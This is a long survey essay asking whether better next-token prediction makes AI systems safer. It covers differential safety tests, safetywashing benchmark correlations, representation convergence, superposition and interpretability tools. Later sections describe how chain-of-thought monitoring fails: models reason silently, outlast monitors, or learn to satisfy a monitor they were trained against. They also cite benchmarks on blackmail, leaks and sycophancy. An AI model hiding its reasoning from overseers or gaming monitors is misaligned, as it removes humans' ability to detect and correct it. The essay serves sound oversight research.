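The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information an observer needs to extract a model of the world. It does not show that the agent plans with that model. Nor does it imply that a system with a good model of the world is an agent or will become one. An encyclopaedia of chess openings, for example, contains a great deal about what follows from each move, but it does not play chess.

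The theorem also doesn't imply that a better agent must be a better compressor of text. The model in the theorem predicts what an agent's actions do in its own environment, while the loss on a sample of code or web pages measures how well a model predicts that text. The theorem is therefore compatible with o3's large advantage over GPT-4o at almost the same loss. RL may have taught o3 about the results of its own actions, or taught it to use knowledge that its base model already had.

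The two kinds of prediction may be growing closer. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now use "world model" for systems ranging from video generators to models that predict future observations and actions together, and that recent work has blurred the boundary between predicting the world and acting in it. A model that predicts its own next action along with what it will observe needs very little extra software to act as an agent.

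### How much prediction supplies

Agents can exist without any pretraining on human data. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random parameters reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through RL alone. But a board game has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that can easily play millions of games. Nobody can let an untrained network run a company a million times to find out what works. For tasks like that, an agent gets nearly all its initial knowledge of what actions do from prediction, along with many examples of people pursuing goals.

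Marks and colleagues cite further mixed evidence on how much later training adds to the abilities a model learns in pretraining. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles.

A model trained only to predict has no lasting goal, no reason to prefer a successful action to a typical one, and little protection against imitating its own mistakes. Prompting the model and running it in a loop provides weak versions of all three, which are enough for it to repair some software. RL provides much stronger versions, and these determine whether an agent can work for hours without supervision. A better predictor is not automatically a better agent, but it takes less RL to turn it into one because it has less left to learn.

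## What it means for research to be differentially safe

Anyone who improves prediction to make models easier to oversee also risks making agents more capable. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on how much the research improves oversight, how much it increases agents' capabilities, and what the researchers would have done instead.

The general idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how quickly technologies arrive and in what order. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, it means developing vaccines and sensors before anyone develops new biological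 weapons. Bostrom counted work as neutral if it helped attack and defence equally.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the idea to AI. A more intelligent system avoids more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user. Safety research can also raise general capability as a side effect, which they call a capabilities externality and others call capability spillover. They recommend that researchers measure how a method affects both safety and general capability, and try to improve the ratio of safety to capability.

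Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, which warns an operator when an input is unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this too, so a researcher could improve the detection score by building a better classifier. But some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count only these as clear progress on safety.

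Research on prediction is harder to classify. Hendrycks and Mazeika list self-supervised learning and pretraining among the techniques that advance both capability and safety, because they make models more accurate, but also more robust and easier to monitor. A better model of the world likewise makes an agent more capable but less likely to cause harm by accident.

### Three tests

People who call a method "good for safety" may have any of three tests in mind:

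- The safety-gain test: the method makes systems safer in some respect.
- The balance test: it raises safety by more than it raises dangerous capability.
- The displacement test: it raises safety by more, relative to dangerous capability, than the work it displaces.

Let $\Delta S$ be the gain in safety and $\Delta C$ the gain in dangerous capability. A method passes the safety-gain test if $\Delta S > 0$. If both kinds of work add some capability and some safety, the other two tests are

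$$\text{balance: } \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} > 1, \qquad \text{displacement: } \frac{\Delta S_{\text{method}} / \Delta C_{\text{method}}}{\Delta S_{\text{displaced}} / \Delta C_{\text{displaced}}} > 1$$

In an invented example, a new way of training predictors adds 4 points of safety and 8 of capability. It could come from an engineer who would otherwise have made ordinary models larger, or from a safety researcher who would otherwise have looked for hidden flaws in existing models.

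| Work | Safety gain | Capability gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction method | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Making models larger | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Looking for hidden flaws | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The method fails the balance test because its ratio of 0.5 is less than 1. It still passes the displacement test if the engineer develops it, since the engineer's old work had a ratio of only 0.1. The world then ends up with 3 more points of safety and 2 fewer of capability than if the engineer had continued that work. If the safety researcher develops the same method, it fails the displacement test, because the work it replaces had a ratio of 3. A method that added 8 points of safety and 4 of capability would pass the balance test with a ratio of 2, but would still fail the displacement test if the safety researcher developed it.

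The displacement test defines differentially safe research, and it is the most useful of the three tests for deciding what to work on. By this test, the same advance in prediction can be a good project for one person and a bad one for another. However, a ratio ignores size. The safety researcher's switch adds 1 point of safety and 7 of capability, and someone who thought a point of safety was worth ten of capability would still approve of it. A method that adds 0.02 points of safety and 0.01 of capability has an excellent ratio but hardly matters.

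Some researchers argue that they must advance capability to study the safety problems of future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems do not require this, and that other people will advance capability anyway. The second point also weakens the case against such work. If another laboratory would have found the same improvement a month later, a safety researcher who finds it first advances capability by only a month. But the gain in safety also lasts only a month, and the researcher gives up whatever else they could have done with the time.

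### Safetywashing

Even the safety-gain test is hard to apply, because many tests of safety also measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the overlap across dozens of language models. Their title is their name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense.
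2. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread, and put the results in a table $B$ with one row per model.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weights $w_j$ (scaled so that their squares add up to 1) that make the weighted totals $c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$ differ as much as possible between models. The total $c_i$ is the capability score of model $i$.
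4. They calculated the rank correlation between these capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer.

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'. Ren and colleagues called a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

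| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
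| GCG | Resists attack text found by an algorithm | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

In one study, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could therefore report better results on truthfulness and ethics by training a larger model on more text, without doing any safety research. The same model would probably flatter its users more and know more about biological weapons.

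One of their examples applies directly to prediction. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, and lower is better. If $a(c)$ is a model's accuracy on the questions where its confidence is $c$, then for yes-or-no questions the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

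Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. Another model is always 99% confident and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.098, because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Pretraining loss also reflects both accuracy and calibration, and it is also lower for the overconfident model (0.47 nats per question, compared with 0.67), so a lower loss does not show that a model has become better calibrated.

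Readers pointed out limits to the correlations in comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the same team. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation between safety and capability may reflect that training. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for biosecurity would turn positive. Ren's team agreed that the correlations are not causal and may change, but defended them as a starting point for finding the problems that larger models will not solve. Their aim resembles the displacement test, since a safety researcher adds little by working on a problem that ordinary progress will fix anyway.

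Later studies found a looser connection between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models released in 2024 and 2025. A combined score on two tests of academic knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at multi-step customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 in 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40. *PropensityBench* (2025) also reports only a weak relationship between models' general ability and their tendency to behave dangerously.

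Comparisons within a family of models give a rough idea of how ordinary progress affects safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, includes three such comparisons. In each, the stronger model gained about 0.6 to 0.7 points of capability, while its score for avoiding harm changed by between −0.09 and +0.11. If that pattern held more widely, a project that replaced ordinary development would displace work with a very low ratio of safety gains to capability gains. Many methods could beat that ratio, and targeted work already can. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced their vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict.

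### Measuring without agreed units

There is no agreed unit for capability or safety, so the balance test is partly arbitrary. Capability indexes such as the ECI have no natural scale, and safety also involves value judgements. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2 only because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

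Safety is not a single quantity either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied the kind of exam statistics used in the ECI to 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. If a new method made a model more truthful but less strict about refusing, someone would have to decide how much each change matters.

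The displacement test avoids part of this problem because it divides one ratio by another. In the invented example, counting each safety point as two would double the prediction method's ratio from 0.5 to 1 and the ratio for making models larger from 0.1 to 0.2. The method would no longer clearly fail the balance test, but its advantage over making models larger would still be fivefold. The displacement test is therefore more robust than the balance test, but it is still not exact, because the doubling cancels out only if both projects affect the same kind of safety and a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale.

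### Who uses the method

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category is well enough defined to be useful, because the same technology can be defensive or offensive depending on who has it. A missile shield protects a country's people, but it may also make the country more willing to strike first because it has less fear of retaliation. An army could use a vaccine to protect its own soldiers while spreading the disease. Nielsen also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers, and suspects that few people would classify it that way today.

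A better prediction method has the same ambiguity. If it reaches a given loss with less computation, a cautious developer can keep its models at their current capability and spend the savings on oversight, while a competitor can train a stronger model for the same money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cautious developer gains 4 points of safety and 2 of capability, and that nine competitors each gain 1 of safety and 5 of capability. The cautious developer's ratio of safety to capability is 2, but the ratio across all ten developers is 13 to 47, or about 0.28.

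This is a good reason to estimate a method's effects across everyone likely to use it, but it does not make the idea useless. Some cases remain fairly clear, such as flame-retardant building materials. For the rest, Nielsen recommends that independent people with different points of view regularly reassess them.

### The danger of a stored jump

Holding back a capability can also backfire. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this about language-model agents in 2023, when companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models but far less on turning them into agents. If a small investment could make agents much better, he argued, withholding it would only delay the improvement until agents became profitable, when investment would rise quickly and capability would jump.

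Christiano guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. Losing a day now to gain half a day later can still be worthwhile if time is more valuable later, when researchers can study dangerous systems directly and governments take them seriously. The trade breaks even if a later day is worth two of today's, and gains twice what it loses if a later day is worth four.

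His second reason was that such agents worked in steps that people could read. He thought it safer to reach a given level of capability through readable steps than through a larger, more opaque model. But he only tentatively favoured better agents, and he strongly discouraged people from working on them as a way to improve safety. He was much more confident that researchers should publish what existing models could do.

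Critics replied that nobody had a workable plan for using the extra time once dangerous systems arrived, so a day gained then might not be worth more than a day gained earlier. They also expected developers to rely more on RL over whole tasks, which would weaken the link between an agent's readable steps and what it was really doing. Developers have since used much more RL, so Christiano's second reason is weaker now than it was in 2023.

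The argument about stored jumps does not depend on readable steps, but it supports work on prediction less strongly, because the later slowdown should be largest where investment is small and companies already spend enormous sums on pretraining. Better prediction could also create a stored jump. If researchers improved base models but did little RL on them, the models might seem harmless until another developer trained them as agents.

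### Evidence that would count

A lower loss would not show that an advance in prediction is differentially safe, and neither would a better score on TruthfulQA, since ordinary progress produces both. A convincing experiment would have to measure the two sides of the ratio separately:

1. Researchers train pairs of models at several sizes, one with the standard method and one with the new method, at equal cost.
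2. They give both models in each pair the same later training, repeat this with different amounts of RL, and measure agentic capability each time.
3. They secretly train a harmful habit into some of the models, and count how often auditors with a fixed amount of time find it.
4. They measure the same two effects for the work that the new method would displace.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends defining changes in capability and in safe behaviour separately, and comparing fixed versions of models from one family. Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute because most measure only one of the two. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 40 safety benchmarks, of which 24 measure safety alone.

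Researchers should compare models at equal agentic capability as well as at equal cost. If auditors found the harmful habit in 60% of the new models and 40% of equally capable standard ones, the new method would have made models easier to oversee, and researchers could conclude this without deciding how much capability a gain in safety is worth. The comparison at equal cost would show how much extra capability developers could get by adopting the method.

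A handful of models would not be enough. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The amount of RL matters because the new models might match the standard ones as agents after a little RL but far outperform them after a lot. A test of lightly trained models would then miss the agentic capability that the method had added.

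## Whether better predictors are easier to understand

If lower loss made models easier to understand, ordinary progress in prediction would improve oversight without anyone aiming for it. There is a reasonable argument that it should. A good compressor has to exploit the regularities in its data, and many regularities in human writing come from the world people write about. A model that predicts this writing well should therefore contain things people would recognise, such as objects, causes and motives. However, Pachocki, who thinks AI progress is largely progress in compression, calls training a compressor a "less interpretable process" than designing a system from scratch.

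### Why concepts might converge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a strong version of the optimistic argument the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but its temperature and density are enough to predict how hard it pushes on the walls of its container. The hypothesis is that the world is full of such summaries, and that any brain, neural network or other system that learns to predict the world efficiently will find roughly the same ones. If so, researchers could look inside a model for the concept of a tree, or of deception, and expect to find it.

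Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks are already converging. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. The numbers in two networks' lists don't correspond, so researchers check whether the same inputs lie close together in both. For $n$ inputs, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network A, and $N_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in network B. The alignment of the two networks is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

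$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training methods and data. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more closely aligned with one another than the weak ones were. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The fewer bits per byte a language model needed to compress web text, the better it aligned with the vision models, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Better alignment here means that the language model grouped the captions more like the way the vision models grouped the pictures.

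The highest alignment score was only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, this means the two models share 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average, while unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

Their explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so a model that has to predict everything has fewer options. Larger networks can get closer to the best option, and Huh and colleagues also think that training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks. For one family of training methods, they support the idea with mathematics. These methods train a network to tell whether two observations occurred close together, and the ideal result is a representation in which the similarity of $a$ and $b$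 equals, apart from a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose forks and plates each appear in 5% of scenes and appear together in 1%. That is four times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If captions mention every fork and plate in the pictures, a network trained on captions will arrive at the same figure. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours. When they arranged colours by how often the colours occur together in photographs, the layout was roughly the same as the one language models learn from text. Both layouts resembled that of human colour perception.

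The proof requires each observation to contain all the information about the event behind it, but real captions don't. No photograph shows what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, alignment improved, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem.

### How much of the convergence is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers a network uses to represent each input. A popular measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs at once. When the lists are long and the inputs few, unrelated networks score well above zero by chance. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers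 usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 24 layers have 576 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two of 48 layers have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance alone would produce:

1. They calculate the best match between layers for the real pairs of pictures and captions.
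2. They shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with an unrelated one, and calculate the best match again. They repeat this many times.
3. They find the score that only 5% of the results exceed, and treat it as zero.
4. They rescale the real score so that a perfect match still counts as 1.

A raw score of 0.40 would become 0.39 if the chance level were 0.02, but only 0.08 if the chance level were 0.35.

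They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared nearest neighbours, the measure Huh and colleagues mainly relied on, stayed near 0.85. Capable models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but there is little evidence that the distances between inputs or their overall arrangement match across models.

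Similarity in how models represent their inputs is also weak evidence that they use them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs similarly but reasoned differently. Networks with random parameters were even more alike, with a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Gröger's results are a reason to be cautious about CKA's absolute values, but the comparison suggests that much of the similarity comes from the shared Transformer design and that training makes networks less alike. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas detect edges in similar ways while the parts of the brain that plan and decide differ greatly between species. How a model plans and decides matters more to an auditor than how it represents its inputs.

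*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If most photographs of cows also show grass, a pattern of activity that appears for these photographs could stand for cows, for grass, or for either. Perfect agreement between two networks would not show which, and neither would measures such as CKA, because they compare only patterns of similarity. An auditor who mistook a grass detector for a cow detector would discover the error when the network was shown a cow without grass, such as one on a beach.

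### Why short code need not be readable

Even a concept that every model shares may be stored in a form that nobody can read. For example, if the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 stand for A, B, C and D, the word BAD becomes 100111. A reader who misses the first digit sees 00111, which spells AAD. Most digits mean nothing on their own, and no spaces show where one letter ends and the next begins. Ordinary writing is easy to follow partly because it is redundant, and compressors remove redundancy.

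Networks can save space in a similar way. Suppose that a network has to keep track of three things that rarely occur together: a French word, a closing bracket and a date. It could use one neuron for each. It could also use only two neurons, with these patterns of activity:

| What the input contains | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French word | 1 | 0 |
| Closing bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
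| Date | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can still tell the patterns apart, but the first neuron now responds to all three things and has no simple meaning. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. It makes the network more compact but harder to understand, and training that rewards only accurate prediction does not discourage it.

The case for natural abstractions also relies on the model being short, which is one part of minimum description length. A short model has to reuse its parts, so it might have one routine for drawing eyes instead of a separate one for each eye. Ordinary pretraining rewards only a low loss, so whether the model is orderly depends on how strongly training favours simple solutions anyway. Huh and colleagues may be too optimistic about this.

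Akarsh Kumar and colleagues tested the point in 2025 with small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and bred new ones from them. The researchers then trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. The pictures looked practically identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing a single parameter could open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, such changes distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any of its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the conventionally trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

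These networks are tiny, and each had only one picture to learn. A language model has to apply what it learns to billions of pages, which should push it towards reusable parts. The experiment still proves that two networks can produce almost the same output, and so have almost the same loss, while being organised very differently inside.

In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people find larger vision networks easier to interpret. They showed participants images that strongly activated one unit of a network and images that had the opposite effect, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Participants did no better with networks that were larger or trained on more data. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and the latest ones seemed harder. The study tested individual units, so it could not detect concepts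 spread across many units, and it concerned vision rather than text. Still, it is the most direct evidence here about human understanding, and it does not support the idea that scale alone makes a network easier to understand.

### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Overseers of current models can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, much more easily than they can read neurons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes this as a rare opportunity because a monitor can search the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

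Better prediction threatens our ability to monitor a model's written reasoning because a better predictor can do more before it has to write anything. A standard Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps. A model that manages three steps at a time has to write down at least three intermediate results before it can answer. One that manages six needs to write down only one, and one that manages all 12 can answer without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

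Pretraining rewards silent reasoning, because writers usually leave out their working. When a textbook prints only the answer to an exercise, the model has to work out that answer without writing any intermediate steps. It has to do the same in Yudkowsky's example of a product followed by its prime factors.

OpenAI researchers have looked for this effect in their own models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how pretraining, network architecture, RL and training on model-written text affect a model's ability to solve problems silently, with no written reasoning, and its controllability, meaning how far it can shape its written reasoning when told to. Lower base-model perplexity and some changes of architecture improved silent reasoning. RL and model-written data could increase controllability.

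Wang, Low and colleagues acknowledge that silent reasoning and controllability are only proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and the reasoning may be accurate. Long tasks also require notes of some kind. But a harmful decision need not take much thought, so a modest amount of silent reasoning could hide one. Wang, Low and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as developers build more intelligent models.

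draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, makes a stronger claim, which is that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without writing their reasoning down. The post asks every leading laboratory to publish its base models' perplexities alongside the time horizons that its models reach without a chain of thought. OpenAI has already done so. The post also points to looped Transformers, which pass their activity through the same layers several times and so fit more steps into each token. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. If so, its silent ability may have grown by more than its loss alone would suggest.

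A trend across one company's successive models is weak evidence of cause by itself, since newer models differ in many ways. The OpenAI study is more informative because it considered pretraining and RL separately and linked them to different abilities. There is also a plausible mechanism. Anthropic has seen similar changes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute also concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

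Kaplan accepts that models can do more without a chain of thought as their loss falls. According to 机器之心, he replies that pretraining also improves the models that act as monitors. This is a fair point about long records of an agent's work, in which a better monitor will notice more. A better monitor helps less when the reasoning never appears in the record, because it then has to infer the reasoning from the model's actions or look at the model's internal activity.

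### Training a model to explain more

Later training can repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$. They measure this by mutual information, which is the number of bits by which reading $C$ reduces an observer's uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

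Suppose an agent is equally likely to approve or reject a payment. Before reading the agent's chain of thought, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the decision. If the chain of thought lets the observer predict the decision with 90% accuracy, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits of information. If the reasoning is empty or irrelevant, it supplies none.

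Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one through training to shorten it, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded this way, the method made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict. It needs no monitor during training, which matters because a model trained against a monitor may learn to satisfy that monitor instead of behaving well.

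However, a chain of thought can have high mutual information with the output, and so earn the reward, without revealing why the model produced that output. For example, one that ended "so I will approve the payment" would predict the output perfectly but could still omit the reason.

### Translating internal activity into words

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain completely how a network works by breaking it down into understandable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and it had become more urgent to find out what models were thinking when they misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,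 Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

Researchers are making more progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. One of Anthropic's methods, the natural language autoencoder, trains Claude to do the translation. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version, which in this case is written in ordinary language. This builds readability into the description, so researchers don't have to hope that it will emerge. The descriptions still need checking, because one could allow good reconstruction by using words in a way that misleads a human reader.

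Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For example, if asked which currency people use in the country where the Colosseum stands, a model has to identify the country as Italy before it can answer "the euro". A good lens would show "Italy" even if the model never wrote it.

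The original lens averaged Jacobians over many positions in text, some of which added a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activity at each layer into clusters, calculated a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learned weights that mostly discarded the bad Jacobians. Their version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this result as preliminary.

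Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity, because models may put less of their thinking into words. Methods like these two, however, address a narrower question than the team's original programme did. Knowing that a model is representing "Italy", or "this is a test", is useful to an investigator, but it doesn't explain how the network computed that representation.

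Better prediction might improve the translations, because a model with a stronger command of language should describe things better, including its own activity. It might equally give the model more to hide, or concepts for which people have no words. The successes so far come from methods that researchers built for the purpose, so they are not evidence that a lower loss alone makes models easier to understand.

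### Comparing models of equal ability

The fairest way to test whether prediction helps oversight is to compare models that are equally good at the same tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) did something close to this for visible reasoning. It found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's capability while being easier to monitor, though this takes more computation. If two agents fix the same bugs, the one with the weaker base model is likely to have written down more of what it was doing.

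On this comparison, better prediction makes a model's visible reasoning less useful for understanding it. But the model's concepts probably become somewhat easier to recognise, because stronger models group inputs in increasingly similar ways and some of those groupings match human perception. A lower loss may therefore help someone find out whether a model has a concept of fraud, but it probably will not help them find out how the model decided to commit fraud, unless the network's designers built it to be readable.

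Only tools for reading internal activity could then make up the difference, and researchers could measure whether they do. They would give a series of base models with steadily lower loss the same further training, then test them on problems whose intermediate steps are known. If the lower-loss models solved more of these problems without writing out the steps, and the tools recovered a constant or growing share of those steps, oversight would be keeping up as prediction improved.

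## Prediction methods designed to be interpretable

Pretraining optimizes a network for prediction but not for interpretability, so some researchers have tried to train for both. Their methods usually restrict the network, which tends to raise its loss. Even a small rise takes a lot of computation to offset. If loss above the floor is proportional to computation to the power −0.15, as in the earlier scaling-law example, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would need about 50% more computation to offset an extra 0.01 nats if the floor is 0.6, or 12% more if it is 0.2. Leading developers are unlikely to adopt a method that requires much more extra computation than this, and a method that nobody uses does little for safety, however good its ratio of safety to capability.

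### Transformers made mostly of zeros

In an ordinary Transformer, each neuron can read from and write to all of the channels that carry information between layers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, cut most of these connections by forcing most of the weights to be zero. The researchers, all at OpenAI, trained small models on Python code in this way:

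1. The network starts dense, with nearly all its weights nonzero, and learns by lowering the usual prediction loss.
2. After every adjustment, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share it keeps shrinks steadily over the first half of training, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.
4. A milder rule leaves only one in four of the neurons' activations nonzero.

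A neuron with only a few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated calculations. To test whether this made the models easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm froze neurons and channels at their average activity to find the smallest set that could do the task alone with a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. This set is called a circuit, and its size is the number of nonzero weights in it. The researchers averaged sizes geometrically, so circuits of 10 and 1,000 weights average 100, which limits the effect of a single very large circuit.

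The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. When the researchers deleted only such circuits, the models did much worse at the tasks.

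Better evidence of understanding comes from a circuit that determines whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the model works this way, a long enough nested list should dilute the average and make the model close the list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers predicted the failure from the circuit before seeing it, which is what an auditor needs to do.

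### What the trade-off curve shows

Gao and colleagues plotted pretraining loss against circuit size. For a network of a given size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the network improved this tradeoff along the whole curve. When they widened it and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, loss and circuit size both fell, because the larger network had more ways to arrange the same number of connections.

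Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Two ways of improving prediction therefore had opposite effects on readability in the same kind of network, so a fall in loss is weak evidence about readability unless one knows how the developer achieved it.

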